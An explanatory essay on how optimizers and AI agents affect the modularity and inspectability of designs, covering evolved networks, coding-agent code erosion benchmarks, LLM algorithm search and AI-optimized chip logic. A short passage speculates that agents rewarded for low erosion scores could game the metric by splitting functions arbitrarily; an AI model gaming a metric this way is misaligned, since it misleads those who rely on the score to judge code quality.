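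The neural networks received input from a simplified eye with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. Each network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides or, after the goal changed, on either side.

Researchers often measure the modularity of such networks with a number called Q. For a network whose connections have no direction,

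Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the network, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the sum of the number of connections at each node in the group. The first term is the share of connections inside the group. The second is the share expected if the connections were random but each node kept the same number. Q is the highest total across all ways of grouping the nodes.

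Two triangles of nodes joined by one connection have seven connections in total, three inside each triangle. Grouping the nodes by triangle gives a Q of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes are connected to one another, no grouping gives a Q above 0.

Kashtan and Alon found that changing goals led to networks with modules that matched the sub-problems, while fixed goals led to networks that were less modular and slower to adapt. Modules form this way only if the new goals share sub-problems with the old ones and the goals change often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that nobody knows how many natural environments meet those conditions.

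The evidence for the effect is also mixed. A later team couldn't reproduce the neural-network result, though it called this conclusion tentative and had not checked the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues included changing goals in some of their experiments, and these did produce modular networks. The effect may depend on details of the setup.

Most design software optimizes for one fixed set of requirements. Real requirements change while the sub-problems stay the same, as when a manufacturer adapts a pump to a new motor, but this usually happens after the search has finished. To get the benefit, an engineer would have to vary the requirements during the search. In the arm-and-camera example from the previous section, the optimizer did not account for the chance that the arm's supplier would change. Switching between the two suppliers' prices during the search would give higher scores to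 designs that cope well with the change.

### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues mainly tested a simpler explanation, that modules appear because selection favors fewer and shorter connections. They used the eight-pixel task with a fixed goal and evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. One set of 50 runs selected only for performance, while the other also penalized connections. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance remained more important.

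The table describes the best network from each run. The figures for Q, accuracy and adaptation are medians.

| Measure | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

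For the adaptation tests, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had solved the first goal perfectly. Finding 50 that had solved "both sides" took 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it.

A constraint or second objective can't raise the best possible score, but it improved the results of these searches because they had limited time. Networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to adjust, and a change to one module is less likely to disrupt the rest. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores appeared all over the map, so selecting for performance alone would not favor modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, were modular.

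Several checks support connection cost as the cause of the modules. Making random changes ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one didn't produce modules, and neither did adding a meaningless second objective. A cost based only on the number of connections, ignoring their length, worked about as well as the original. Clune and colleagues also report that another group got modules by adding a connection cost when optimizing computer chip architectures. In related simulations, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that modules arranged in a hierarchy evolved with a connection cost but not without one.

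The effect isn't guaranteed, though. In 44 percent of the runs with a connection cost, the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules. The networks were also tiny, with at most 23 nodes, and the task divided neatly in two. Clune and colleagues cite Jacobs and Jordan (1992), who found that a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular, but Bullinaria (2001) didn't get the same result with other learning methods.

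Q can also be high in a network with no obvious modules. Six nodes in a simple chain have a Q of 0.30, almost as high as that of the two triangles. Removing connections can therefore raise Q without giving the parts separate jobs. This may explain why the connection cost raised Q even on a task that required information from all eight pixels.

Béna and Goodman (2021) tested the link between structure and function directly in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* and found that dividing a neural network into modules doesn't in general guarantee that each module specializes. An inspector who sees modules in a network's wiring therefore still has to check what each one does. A summary of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, suggests that specialization may require extremely narrow bottlenecks between modules.

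In engineering, the pressure toward modules depends on the resources that connections use. Wires on a chip take up space, use energy and delay signals, so an optimizer that penalizes these effects is under some pressure to keep most connections local. In software, a dependency between two distant pieces of code may use almost no extra resources when the program runs. No optimizer can penalize connections that its model leaves out. If Thompson had penalized wires, his search might have used fewer, but cells could still have affected one another through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

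### A language model returns to a simpler design

Language-model agents can also simplify a design when simplicity is not part of the objective. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that designed programs to solve a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A solver has to set N variables to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Zhang and colleagues judged solvers by their reach, the largest tested N at which a solver solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a limited number of steps.

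Design 7 added a correction to the original solver that multiplied three main factors. In later designs, the agents added thresholds, special curves and other adjustments. Reach peaked at 1,280 variables, and further additions did not increase it. Design 285 had 24 adjustable parameters and a recorded reach of only 320 variables.

For its successor, design 298, the agents discarded the accumulated additions and went back to the three factors of design 7. Design 298 had 13 parameters and a reach of 640, half the earlier best but twice that of its parent. The agents then added new factors to this simpler base. Reach returned to 1,280 with design 321 and rose to 1,810 with design 339. The final version, design 340, had 19 parameters.

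These comparisons are rough because the system gave more computing time to designs that looked promising. The shortest tests stopped after 10,000 steps. Design 285's recorded step count was below that limit, while design 298's was more than six times higher, so the result for design 285, the parent, may understate its performance. Similarly, the designs that reached 1,280 before the simplification used more steps than the middle level of testing allowed, and design 298 did not.

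It is also unclear how much the simplification contributed to the later success. Zhang and colleagues removed each factor from design 340 in turn. Removing any of the three original factors cut reach to 905 or 453, but removing either of the two main factors added after design 298 left reach at 1,810 and increased the number of steps by 15 to 19 percent. They didn't remove both of these later factors at once, and Thompson's experiment showed that parts that seem dispensable one at a time can matter together. Much of the improvement may have come from tuning the parameters, which doubled the reach of one design without changing its structure. Nobody continued from the complicated version for as long, so there is no direct comparison.

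Even so, the episode shows that an agent can delete its predecessors' work and accept a simpler design. The objective didn't explicitly penalize extra parameters or longer code. The instructions may have helped, because they gave each designer agent the original solver and the task of making one small, principled change to it. The numerical optimizer in the same system only tuned parameter values, so it couldn't have reorganized the solver.

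That optimizer did make the solver harder to read. One of the three factors is supposed to act when a measure of how close a condition is to being satisfied falls within a band. The optimizer set the band's lower edge at 0.335, above its upper edge of 0.282. The factor still works because both edges are gradual, but it never rises above about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a reader would not expect from the names in the code.

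People also set the main interface in advance. Every solver had to be a single file that supplied its variables, the equations for updating them, and its adjustable parameters. The agents could edit anything in these components without changing the program that ran the tests. Zhang and colleagues say this modularity made the automated search possible.

### Which reasons for modules still apply to AI designers

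Human designers use modules partly because they can't keep thousands of details in mind. Numerical search doesn't have this limit, so a topology optimization program can adjust hundreds of thousands of elements together without needing to understand any of them. A language model can take in much more text at once than a person can remember, so it can manage larger designs without dividing them up, but the amount is still limited. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent that planned the research received summaries of a limited number of experiments and chose a few to read in detail. When a project is too large for an agent to read in full, the agent needs reliable descriptions of the rest, which a good interface provides.

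Modules also let people work at the same time without constantly consulting each other. The MIT study questions use internet names as an example. The person responsible for one laboratory's computers can name a machine "ginger" and be sure its full name is unique, because everyone else controls only their own part of the naming system. Many agents building parts of one product would have the same need to work independently. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this need by having each designer agent write a complete solver. A single optimizer that controls the whole design needs to divide the work only if the problem is too large to solve in one piece.

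The case for reusing parts is weaker if an AI system can cheaply design a new one for every product. A custom part may also fit better than a standard one. But an old part has a record of how it behaves in use. If a valve has worked in thousands of machines for ten years, engineers have to build up that record again for its replacement, even if the replacement cost little to design.

Testing is probably the reason for using modules that AI changes least. The eight-pixel network has 256 possible inputs. If separate modules handle the two sides, an engineer can test 16 patterns on each side and then the four ways of combining their answers, or 36 tests in all. With 20 pixels on each side, testing the modules separately takes about 2 million tests, while testing them together takes about a trillion. A faster computer speeds up both but doesn't remove the difference. Testing the modules separately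 is enough only if they don't otherwise affect each other.

Repair depends more on who maintains a product than on who designed it. A mechanic wants to replace a worn bearing without replacing anything else, whether a person or a program designed the machine. An optimizer will ignore ease of repair unless someone includes repair costs in the objective, and a manufacturer that doesn't pay for repairs may leave them out. Software is different because an agent might rewrite a faulty program instead of repairing one module. The rewrite could introduce new faults in code that used to work, so somebody would have to test the whole program again.

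AI could make the biggest difference to the cost of revision. In the arm-and-camera example, the joint design was cheaper on average only if the chance of a new supplier was below one in three, assuming that redesigning and reinspecting the camera cost at least $20,000. If AI reduces that cost to $5,000, the joint design is cheaper on average if the chance is below two in three, and if the work is free, the fixed interface is never cheaper. AI may well bring the cost of redesign close to zero, but the cost of reinspection will fall less if a person still has to check the new camera. Without a fixed interface, that person may also have to recheck the arm.

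## What coding agents do to the structure of software

Coding agents use language models to write and edit software. Because those models learned from human-written code, the agents usually divide a program into named functions and files without being asked.

Developers then train the models further on programming tasks that a computer can check automatically. In its simplest form, the reward is

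r = 1 if the code passes every test, and r = 0 otherwise

A program with clear modules and a program written as one enormous function both earn a reward of 1 if they pass the tests, so this reward neither encourages nor discourages structure. In contrast, a search that minimizes weight improves its score with every gram it removes.

### Why copying wins at every step

Structure can still decay without pressure against it, because keeping a program tidy takes work. Suppose users keep asking for new options in a command-line program. The agent can handle each option by copying ten lines from an earlier one and editing them, or it can write a shared helper function of 20 lines, plus two lines for each option. After seven options, copying has produced 70 lines, while the helper would have needed 34.

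But each request is for only one more option. Adding the third by copying the code again takes ten new lines, while switching all three options to a helper takes 26 and might break the two that already work. Copying is the smaller change at every step, so an agent that considers only the current request never writes the helper. People face the same temptation, but a programmer who expects to maintain the program has a reason to write the helper early.

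Changing the goals produced modules in some of the evolution experiments described earlier, because circuits that adapted quickly took over the population. Changing requirements don't have this effect when a single agent writes the code, because nobody discards the programs that adapt badly and the agent continues from whatever it wrote last time.

Most tests of coding agents wouldn't detect the decay. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks in which they build on their own code for 5 to 15 steps. The best model completed every step in only 18.5 percent of its attempts. With few exceptions, the graders check a program only through its commands or file formats, so that they don't penalize a correct solution for its internal structure. This is fair to the agents because there are many good ways to organize a program, but it also allows a badly organized program to get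 full marks. *Learning to Commit* (2026) likewise notes that evaluations judge code almost exclusively by whether it passes tests, and don't measure whether new code reuses existing code or fits the project's architecture.

### SlopCodeBench

Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* measures structure directly. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, then searches that recognize the grammar of the code, then automatic corrections. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to divide the code internally. Its session is reset between checkpoints, so it has to work from the code without the context it had when writing it.

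The benchmark's first measure is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

erosion = Σ m(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10, divided by Σ m(f) over all functions

where m(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC(f) is the cyclomatic complexity of function f, which counts the independent paths through it and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. SLOC(f) is its number of lines of code. The second measure is verbosity:

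verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines, divided by all lines

A list of 205 rules defines the wasteful patterns, such as writing out by hand a calculation that Python already provides.

At the first checkpoint of one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent first used a standard library to read command-line options, then replaced it with a loop that handled seven options separately, each with two nearly identical branches. It never wrote a helper for these branches. By the formula, the main function's weight m(f) grew from about 80 to about 1,425. If the rest of the program had been 30 small functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 3, erosion would have risen from 0.23 to 0.84.

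This pattern was common. The first version of the benchmark, from March 2026, had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. Erosion rose in 80 percent of its runs and verbosity in about 90 percent. In the larger version, with 15 agents, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Erosion is a share of the total, so the natural growth of a program as it does more doesn't explain the rise by itself.

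#### Comparison with human code

The benchmark's developers also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human repositories, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Erosion increased over time in 53 percent of the human repositories. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which was about the same in hobby projects as in major frameworks.

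The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is weaker because a checkpoint can add a whole feature, while a programmer's change may fix a single line. The programmers also worked on different problems and without the agents' instructions. The standard prompt contains an instruction to write a program that fully meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do," so an agent that ignores structure is arguably doing what it was told.

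#### Better instructions and newer models

The developers therefore tried a prompt that lists the kinds of bloat to avoid. It lowered erosion by 34 to 58 percent in the three models they tested. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.5 and several other results. "Solved" means the program passed the tests for a checkpoint and all earlier ones.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
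| Human repositories, average | 0.34 | 0.19 | not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort, told to avoid bloat | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
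| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |

With the special prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository and only slightly more verbose, but the model solved 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints than without it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved as many as before, so the prompt doesn't always reduce the number solved. In most cases, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The prompt made the initial code cleaner but didn't get the agents to reorganize the program as it grew.

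More effort also helped. At extra-high effort, which lets the model reason more, Opus 5.5 produced much less eroded code than at medium effort, at about four times the cost. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at that setting was below the human average, although its erosion was still well above the human average. But GPT-6 Sol had an erosion of 0.75 even at extra-high effort, and a fifth of its lines were duplicates.

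The verbosity figures depend heavily on how the benchmark counts wasteful lines. An earlier edition of Snorkel AI's leaderboard gave Opus 4.7 a verbosity of 0.36, compared with 0.48 in the later edition, while its erosion was nearly the same in both. Some of the counting rules also concern trivial style issues that would hardly slow an inspector down.

Erosion is more relevant to inspection, but it doesn't measure modularity. If an agent splits a function with a complexity of 12 into two arbitrary parts with complexities of 6 and 7, neither part counts toward erosion, even if they share a dozen variables and nobody can understand one without the other. Erosion also had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint. The number of lines was a somewhat better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21.

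Other benchmarks have begun to score design more directly. Snorkel AI also lists Senior SWE-bench, on which the best models reach a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7 percent, and LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design code libraries for other agents to use and has a best result of 48.9 percent. If developers train models on such scores, the training will directly reward structure, or at least code that the benchmarks score as well structured.

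### The same changes made by agents and developers

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who had made the same changes. Its dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 tasks built from 963 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in six popular Python repositories. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, typically one to three weeks of a developer's work. The agent receives either one request at a time or all the requirements at the start, and in both cases it has to keep earlier features working.

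Shastry and colleagues ran agents on smaller subsets of these tasks and analyzed the results with SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it. They compared cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is to follow and gives extra weight to nested decisions, and technical debt, which estimates the work needed to fix the problems SonarQube finds. The agents' code was worse than the developers' on both measures, even when the agents had resolved the issues. Testing each pull request separately, starting from clean human code, overstated the agents' success by as much as 20 percentage points.

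Because the tasks are the same, this is stronger evidence of a difference than SlopCodeBench's comparison with unrelated repositories. But the agents' instructions included the names and signatures of the functions and classes that the developers had added or changed. A signature (a function's name, inputs and output) is a large part of a function's interface, so the extra complexity arose mostly behind interfaces that people had designed. Other programmers had probably also reviewed the developers' code, which would have removed some of its faults.

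### Whether the next change is harder

Complicated code matters less if later programmers can work with it just as well. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks from four existing benchmarks. They removed the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the tests for the original behavior and didn't already solve the next task. An agent then tried the next task twice, once starting from the human functions and once from the rewritten ones.

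The four models tested included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. Scores fell most for reorganizing existing code, by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for fixing bugs. The individual figures are noisy because each combination ran only once per task, and one benchmark had just 16 tasks on which all the models could be compared.

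The common measures of complexity mostly didn't explain which tasks went wrong. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, a human function might report an error when it receives an empty list, while the agent's version returns an empty result. Both pass the tests if no test uses an empty list. A later change that relies on the error will then work with the human version but fail with the agent's. An inspector looking for long or tangled functions wouldn't notice this dependency.

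Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third changes both from the developers' code for the earlier changes and from the same system's own code for them. In the table, an attempt succeeds if the program passes the tests for the new change and all earlier changes.

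| Condition of the agent's earlier code | Attempts from each starting point | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all the harm came from faults that the agents had introduced earlier and rarely repaired. When the earlier code worked, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. The size and complexity of the earlier changes didn't predict failure, although agents gained more from simpler earlier code.

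One of the failures shows neglect of structure at a small scale. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python, which no longer had a function the library used. The developer defined a substitute once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places the task exercised. The agent failed the next task when it started from its own code, but succeeded when it started from the developer's version.

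The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. On the new task alone, Pan and colleagues found a difference of −1.4 points for working code, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to +1.1. That interval includes both no effect and a drop almost as large as the average Patel and colleagues found for bug fixes. The work was also different. Pan and colleagues' reference changes had a median of only 17 lines, and at most two came before the last task, so most of each repository was still human code. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite functions that the next task was likely to change. Bloat that builds up over 50 changes might do more harm than either study could detect.

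Evidence from ordinary software projects is less direct. Patel and colleagues cite several large analyses of code on GitHub that report more duplication and more frequent rewriting as AI assistants spread. Other things changed in the same years, so the timing doesn't show that AI was the cause. SlopCodeBench examined 321 human repositories with changes both before and after January 2024. Erosion increased by a median of only 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002. If AI assistance has degraded these projects, the effect so far is much smaller than in the benchmark, perhaps because people still review and reorganize the code.

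These studies all either measure code with software or have another agent change it. Patel and colleagues left out the case in which people extend agent-written code, because it would require recruiting many developers. Bloat may be a bigger obstacle for a human inspector than the experiments with agents suggest, because an agent can search a 5,000-line file in seconds and a person can't.

### Bloated instead of stripped

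Coding agents can make designs hard to inspect by leaving in unnecessary code, whereas numerical optimizers can do so by removing spare material. Topology optimization removes a backup member from a bracket because the material improves the score more elsewhere. A coding agent leaves a duplicated block in place because removing it wouldn't change the score, so its programs often contain far more code than they need.

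The extra code doesn't provide redundancy, because a second copy of a block handles a different case and contains the same mistakes. It can't take over when the first copy fails, as a backup pump would. Duplication also makes repairs less reliable. If a faulty block exists in seven places and a programmer has a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, the chance of missing at least one is about 30 percent.

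Neglect is easier to reverse, though. Someone can merge the copies or split a long function without changing what the program does, then run the old tests to check, whereas nobody can add a missing load path to a finished bracket. The effect of the special prompt also suggests that agents can write tidier code but often don't when the task doesn't call for it. The remedy for neglect is to ask for structure, allow for the extra effort and review the result. With a numerical search, someone has to turn the missing feature into a constraint or part of the objective.

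The distinction could disappear if developers rewarded agents for low erosion. The agents would then be under direct pressure to lower their erosion scores, and it would be easier to do that by cutting functions into arbitrary pieces than by finding good boundaries. The resulting program could have a lower erosion score but be harder to follow than before.

### A search that produced readable algorithms

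Language models can also be used to search intensively for better performance. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to improve algorithms for computer systems. A language model writes a candidate algorithm, and an evaluator scores it by running it on a fixed set of workloads. OpenEvolve stores the candidate, then gives the model a selection of earlier candidates and their scores so that it can write a better version. The cycle repeats until the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

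One task was to spread the parts of a large AI model across many processors so that none was overloaded. The search found an algorithm that rebalanced the load five times as fast as the best known one. Another task was to run computing jobs across several regions on discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. The search's solution saved roughly 30 percent more than an expert's design. Other tasks involved database queries that use language models and the order in which a database processes transactions. Most tasks took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars.

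The search did not require readable code, but Cheng and colleagues report that in every case they could "readily understand the generated solutions" and identify the main ideas. Thompson's search also had a single score and no reward for clarity, yet it produced a circuit that he could only partly explain. An important difference is probably how each search makes new candidates. Thompson's program flipped bits, so it could reach any circuit that the chip allowed. A language model writes each new version in ordinary code, with named variables and familiar methods, so it mostly proposes algorithms that a person might have written. The agents that went back to a simpler puzzle solver, described in the previous section, worked similarly.

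The tasks also made the results easier to understand. Cheng and colleagues point out that the search usually has to change only a small part of a system, such as the central logic of a scheduler. The experts who judged the results had set the problems themselves, so they knew what each algorithm was for and what it had to work with. Most of the searches also ran in a simulator, partly because the real system's code was often too long for the models to read at once. This meant people had already separated the algorithm from the rest of the system.

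That separation may not last. Cheng and colleagues expect such searches to extend across several components as the tools improve, for instance in the design of complex distributed protocols (the rules many computers use to coordinate their work). They call keeping the code interpretable in those cases an important topic for future research.

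## AI-optimized chip logic that is verified but not understood

Language models now also write and rewrite the code that describes computer chips. Chip design has unusually strong verification tools, including software that can prove a rewritten circuit gives the same output as the original for every possible input. A company could therefore build a chip with logic that none of its engineers can explain and still have good evidence that the logic is correct.

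### From hardware code to a finished chip

Engineers usually describe digital logic at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. RTL code specifies which registers store bits between ticks of the chip's clock, and how the logic between the registers calculates their next values. A change to this code typically goes through six steps:

1. Engineers simulate the code on test inputs and compare the results with a reference model.
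2. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them.
3. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the netlist computes the same function as the code.
4. Layout software places the gates on the chip and routes the wires.
5. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path between registers, to check that signals arrive before the next tick.
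6. Physical checks look for problems such as interference between wires and shapes that the factory can't make reliably.

The design then goes to the factory, a milestone called tape-out.

Hardly anyone reads the netlist, which can contain millions of gates. Synthesis software has optimized netlists for decades, and engineers accept the result because the RTL stays readable and an equivalence checker confirms that the netlist matches it. Parnas proposed a similar arrangement for software, in which modules exist in the version people read but not in the finished product. A language model that rewrites the RTL changes the version people read.

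Later design steps can overturn the results of earlier ones. Frostbite, a processor that the startup Architect Labs credits to its AI systems, reached 800 megahertz in early synthesis but only 500 megahertz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

Timing engineers call the spare time on a path its slack. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, runs at 1.70 gigahertz in the company's labs, and that its engineers plan to raise this to as much as 1.80. At 1.70 gigahertz, the clock ticks every 588 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a path that takes 540 has 48 picoseconds of slack. At 1.80 gigahertz, it has only 16. The engineers themselves would be using up two thirds of that path's slack to make the clock 6 percent faster, unless they also raise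 the voltage to speed up the gates.

### A proof that doesn't explain the circuit

Consider a circuit that takes three bits and outputs whichever value at least two of them have. An engineer would probably write this voter as

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

which is easy to read, since it lists the three pairs that could agree on a 1. An optimizer might replace it with

a XOR ((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c))

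This version has four gates instead of five, although each XOR gate usually needs more transistors than an AND gate. Most readers couldn't tell what it does without working through the cases:

| a | b | c | Plain voter | a XOR b | a XOR c | Rewritten voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
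| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two voters agree in all eight rows, which proves they compute the same function. A table like this is impractical for larger circuits. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

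An equivalence checker instead feeds the same inputs x to both designs, A and B, and searches for a case in which

A(x) XOR B(x) = 1

This is a logic puzzle of the same general kind as the 3-SAT problems described earlier. Any solution is an input on which the designs differ, so if the checker proves that no solution exists, the designs are equivalent.

Someone who sees only the rewritten voter and the proof doesn't learn that the circuit takes a vote. The proof also can't show that the circuit should take a vote. If the requirement was to output 1 whenever any input is 1, both versions are wrong, but they still pass the equivalence check.

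Engineers can keep the plain voter as the reference version and use the rewritten one only to make the chip. An inspector then reads the plain code and relies on the proof that the two versions are equivalent. This works well if engineers keep both versions up to date and the checker can finish the proof. Checkers usually divide a large proof at points where the two designs match, such as corresponding registers. The more thoroughly an optimizer reorganizes a circuit, the fewer of these points remain. Clear internal boundaries therefore help verification as well as inspection. Multipliers with very different internal structures, for example, are notoriously hard to compare.

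### When a proof approves the removal of a backup

Chips for spacecraft often store an important bit in three registers and use a voter to read it. If radiation flips one, the other two outvote it. But without faults, the registers always hold the same value, so the voter's output always equals the value in the first register. An optimizer set to reduce area can therefore delete the other two registers and the voter.

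A basic equivalence checker matches registers one by one and might flag the missing ones. A sequential equivalence checker compares only the outputs over time after a reset, so the design would pass without the backup registers. That result would be correct, because the two designs behave identically as long as nothing goes wrong. The backup registers resemble the middle bar in Zhou and Fleury's structure, which carried no load until another bar broke.

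Suppose each register has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the circuit next refreshes it, and flips are independent. With three registers and a voter, the output is wrong only if at least two registers flip, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. Reducing the circuit to a single register makes an error more than 300,000 times as likely without changing any result in the proof.

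Unused states raise a similar problem. A controller with five states needs three bits to record its current state, but three bits have eight possible values. A careful designer adds logic that resets the controller if it lands on one of the three spare values. The controller never reaches those values in a fault-free model, so an optimizer can remove the reset logic and still pass the check. A voltage glitch might then leave the controller stuck until someone switches the power off and on.

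Some redundant logic protects nothing. A register may hold a leftover copy of a value that the circuit could easily calculate, and removing it then saves power without reducing protection. A reviewer can't tell from the power saved whether a deleted register was a backup, so they have to find out what each one did when something went wrong. Conventional synthesis software deletes duplicate registers too, and engineers mark the ones it must keep. These marks document a safety margin, but only if the person who added the backup remembered to mark it.

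Engineers can also include the fault in the check by requiring the output to stay correct after any single register flips, and the shortened design then fails the check. As with fail-safe topology optimization, this covers only faults that someone has described. If layout software places the three registers side by side to shorten the wires, one particle may flip two of them, which the single-flip requirement doesn't cover. Equivalence checkers also treat every gate as purely digital, so they can't detect the effects through power wiring or electromagnetic coupling that Thompson suspected in his evolved circuit.

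### Logic that affects only speed

Some logic can't cause a wrong answer even if nobody understands it. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and its replacement policy chooses what to discard when the cache is full. A bad choice only slows the processor, which then has to fetch the discarded data again from main memory. Replacement policies are therefore a fairly safe target for an AI search if the logic around them is correct. However, a strange policy's performance on programs that the search didn't try remains uncertain.

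But speed can reveal information. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use the timing of a processor's cache to infer secret data. Human engineers had designed the processors, and the processors' final results were correct, but the specifications didn't cover what an attacker could learn from the timing.

An optimizer could introduce a security flaw that some equivalence checks miss. Suppose it saves energy by making a circuit that checks eight-letter lowercase passwords stop at the first wrong letter. The circuit still accepts and rejects the same passwords, but an attacker who can measure when it stops can find the letters one at a time, in at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. An equivalence check that compares only the final answers would pass this circuit, while one that compares the outputs at every clock cycle would reject it.

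### The cost of strict conditions

Comparing every tick also rejects some safe designs. If a new multiplier finishes in two ticks instead of three, and the surrounding logic waits for a "done" signal, the change is harmless. The strict check still rejects the design because the result arrives early.

Basic timing analysis can be too strict in a similar way, because it adds up the delays along a path without checking whether a signal can ever travel the whole path. Suppose the slowest usable path takes 500 picoseconds, and a path that no combination of inputs can ever send a signal along takes 600. The analysis would limit the clock to 1.67 gigahertz, although the chip could run at 2.

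A strict timing condition, like a fixed interface, can make the best available design worse. Engineers can recover the lost performance by telling the timing software to ignore an unused path. This exception is safe only while the surrounding logic keeps the path unused. If someone changes that logic without knowing about the exception, signals may arrive late. The exception therefore creates a dependence between two parts of the chip that the strict condition avoided.

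The strict condition is therefore partly unnecessary and partly a safety margin against changes in the surrounding logic. An AI system that could find and prove thousands of such exceptions would make chips faster, but someone would have to recheck them whenever that logic changed.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño is a chip that runs trained language models. OpenAI designed the whole system, and Broadcom worked mainly on the physical design and manufacturing, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). A team that averaged fewer than 100 people took nine months to go from the first RTL code to fabrication. For some components, they used XLS, an open-source tool first developed at Google. XLS lets engineers describe hardware in something close to ordinary program code and converts it to Verilog. Engineers could ask a language model to analyze or rewrite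 the program-like code and then check the result.

AI helped optimize the Jalapeño chip's arithmetic circuits, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI said at the Hot Chips conference that AI-guided optimization had made certain matrix multiplication units 10 percent smaller than a human-optimized version. The figure applies only to those units, so if they filled 30 percent of the chip, for example, the whole chip would be 3 percent smaller.

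The human designers had also been under pressure to save area, so this comparison is fairer than most, but it doesn't show where the 10 percent came from. Better-arranged arithmetic would make the design little harder to inspect, while the loss of error-detecting logic could matter a lot.

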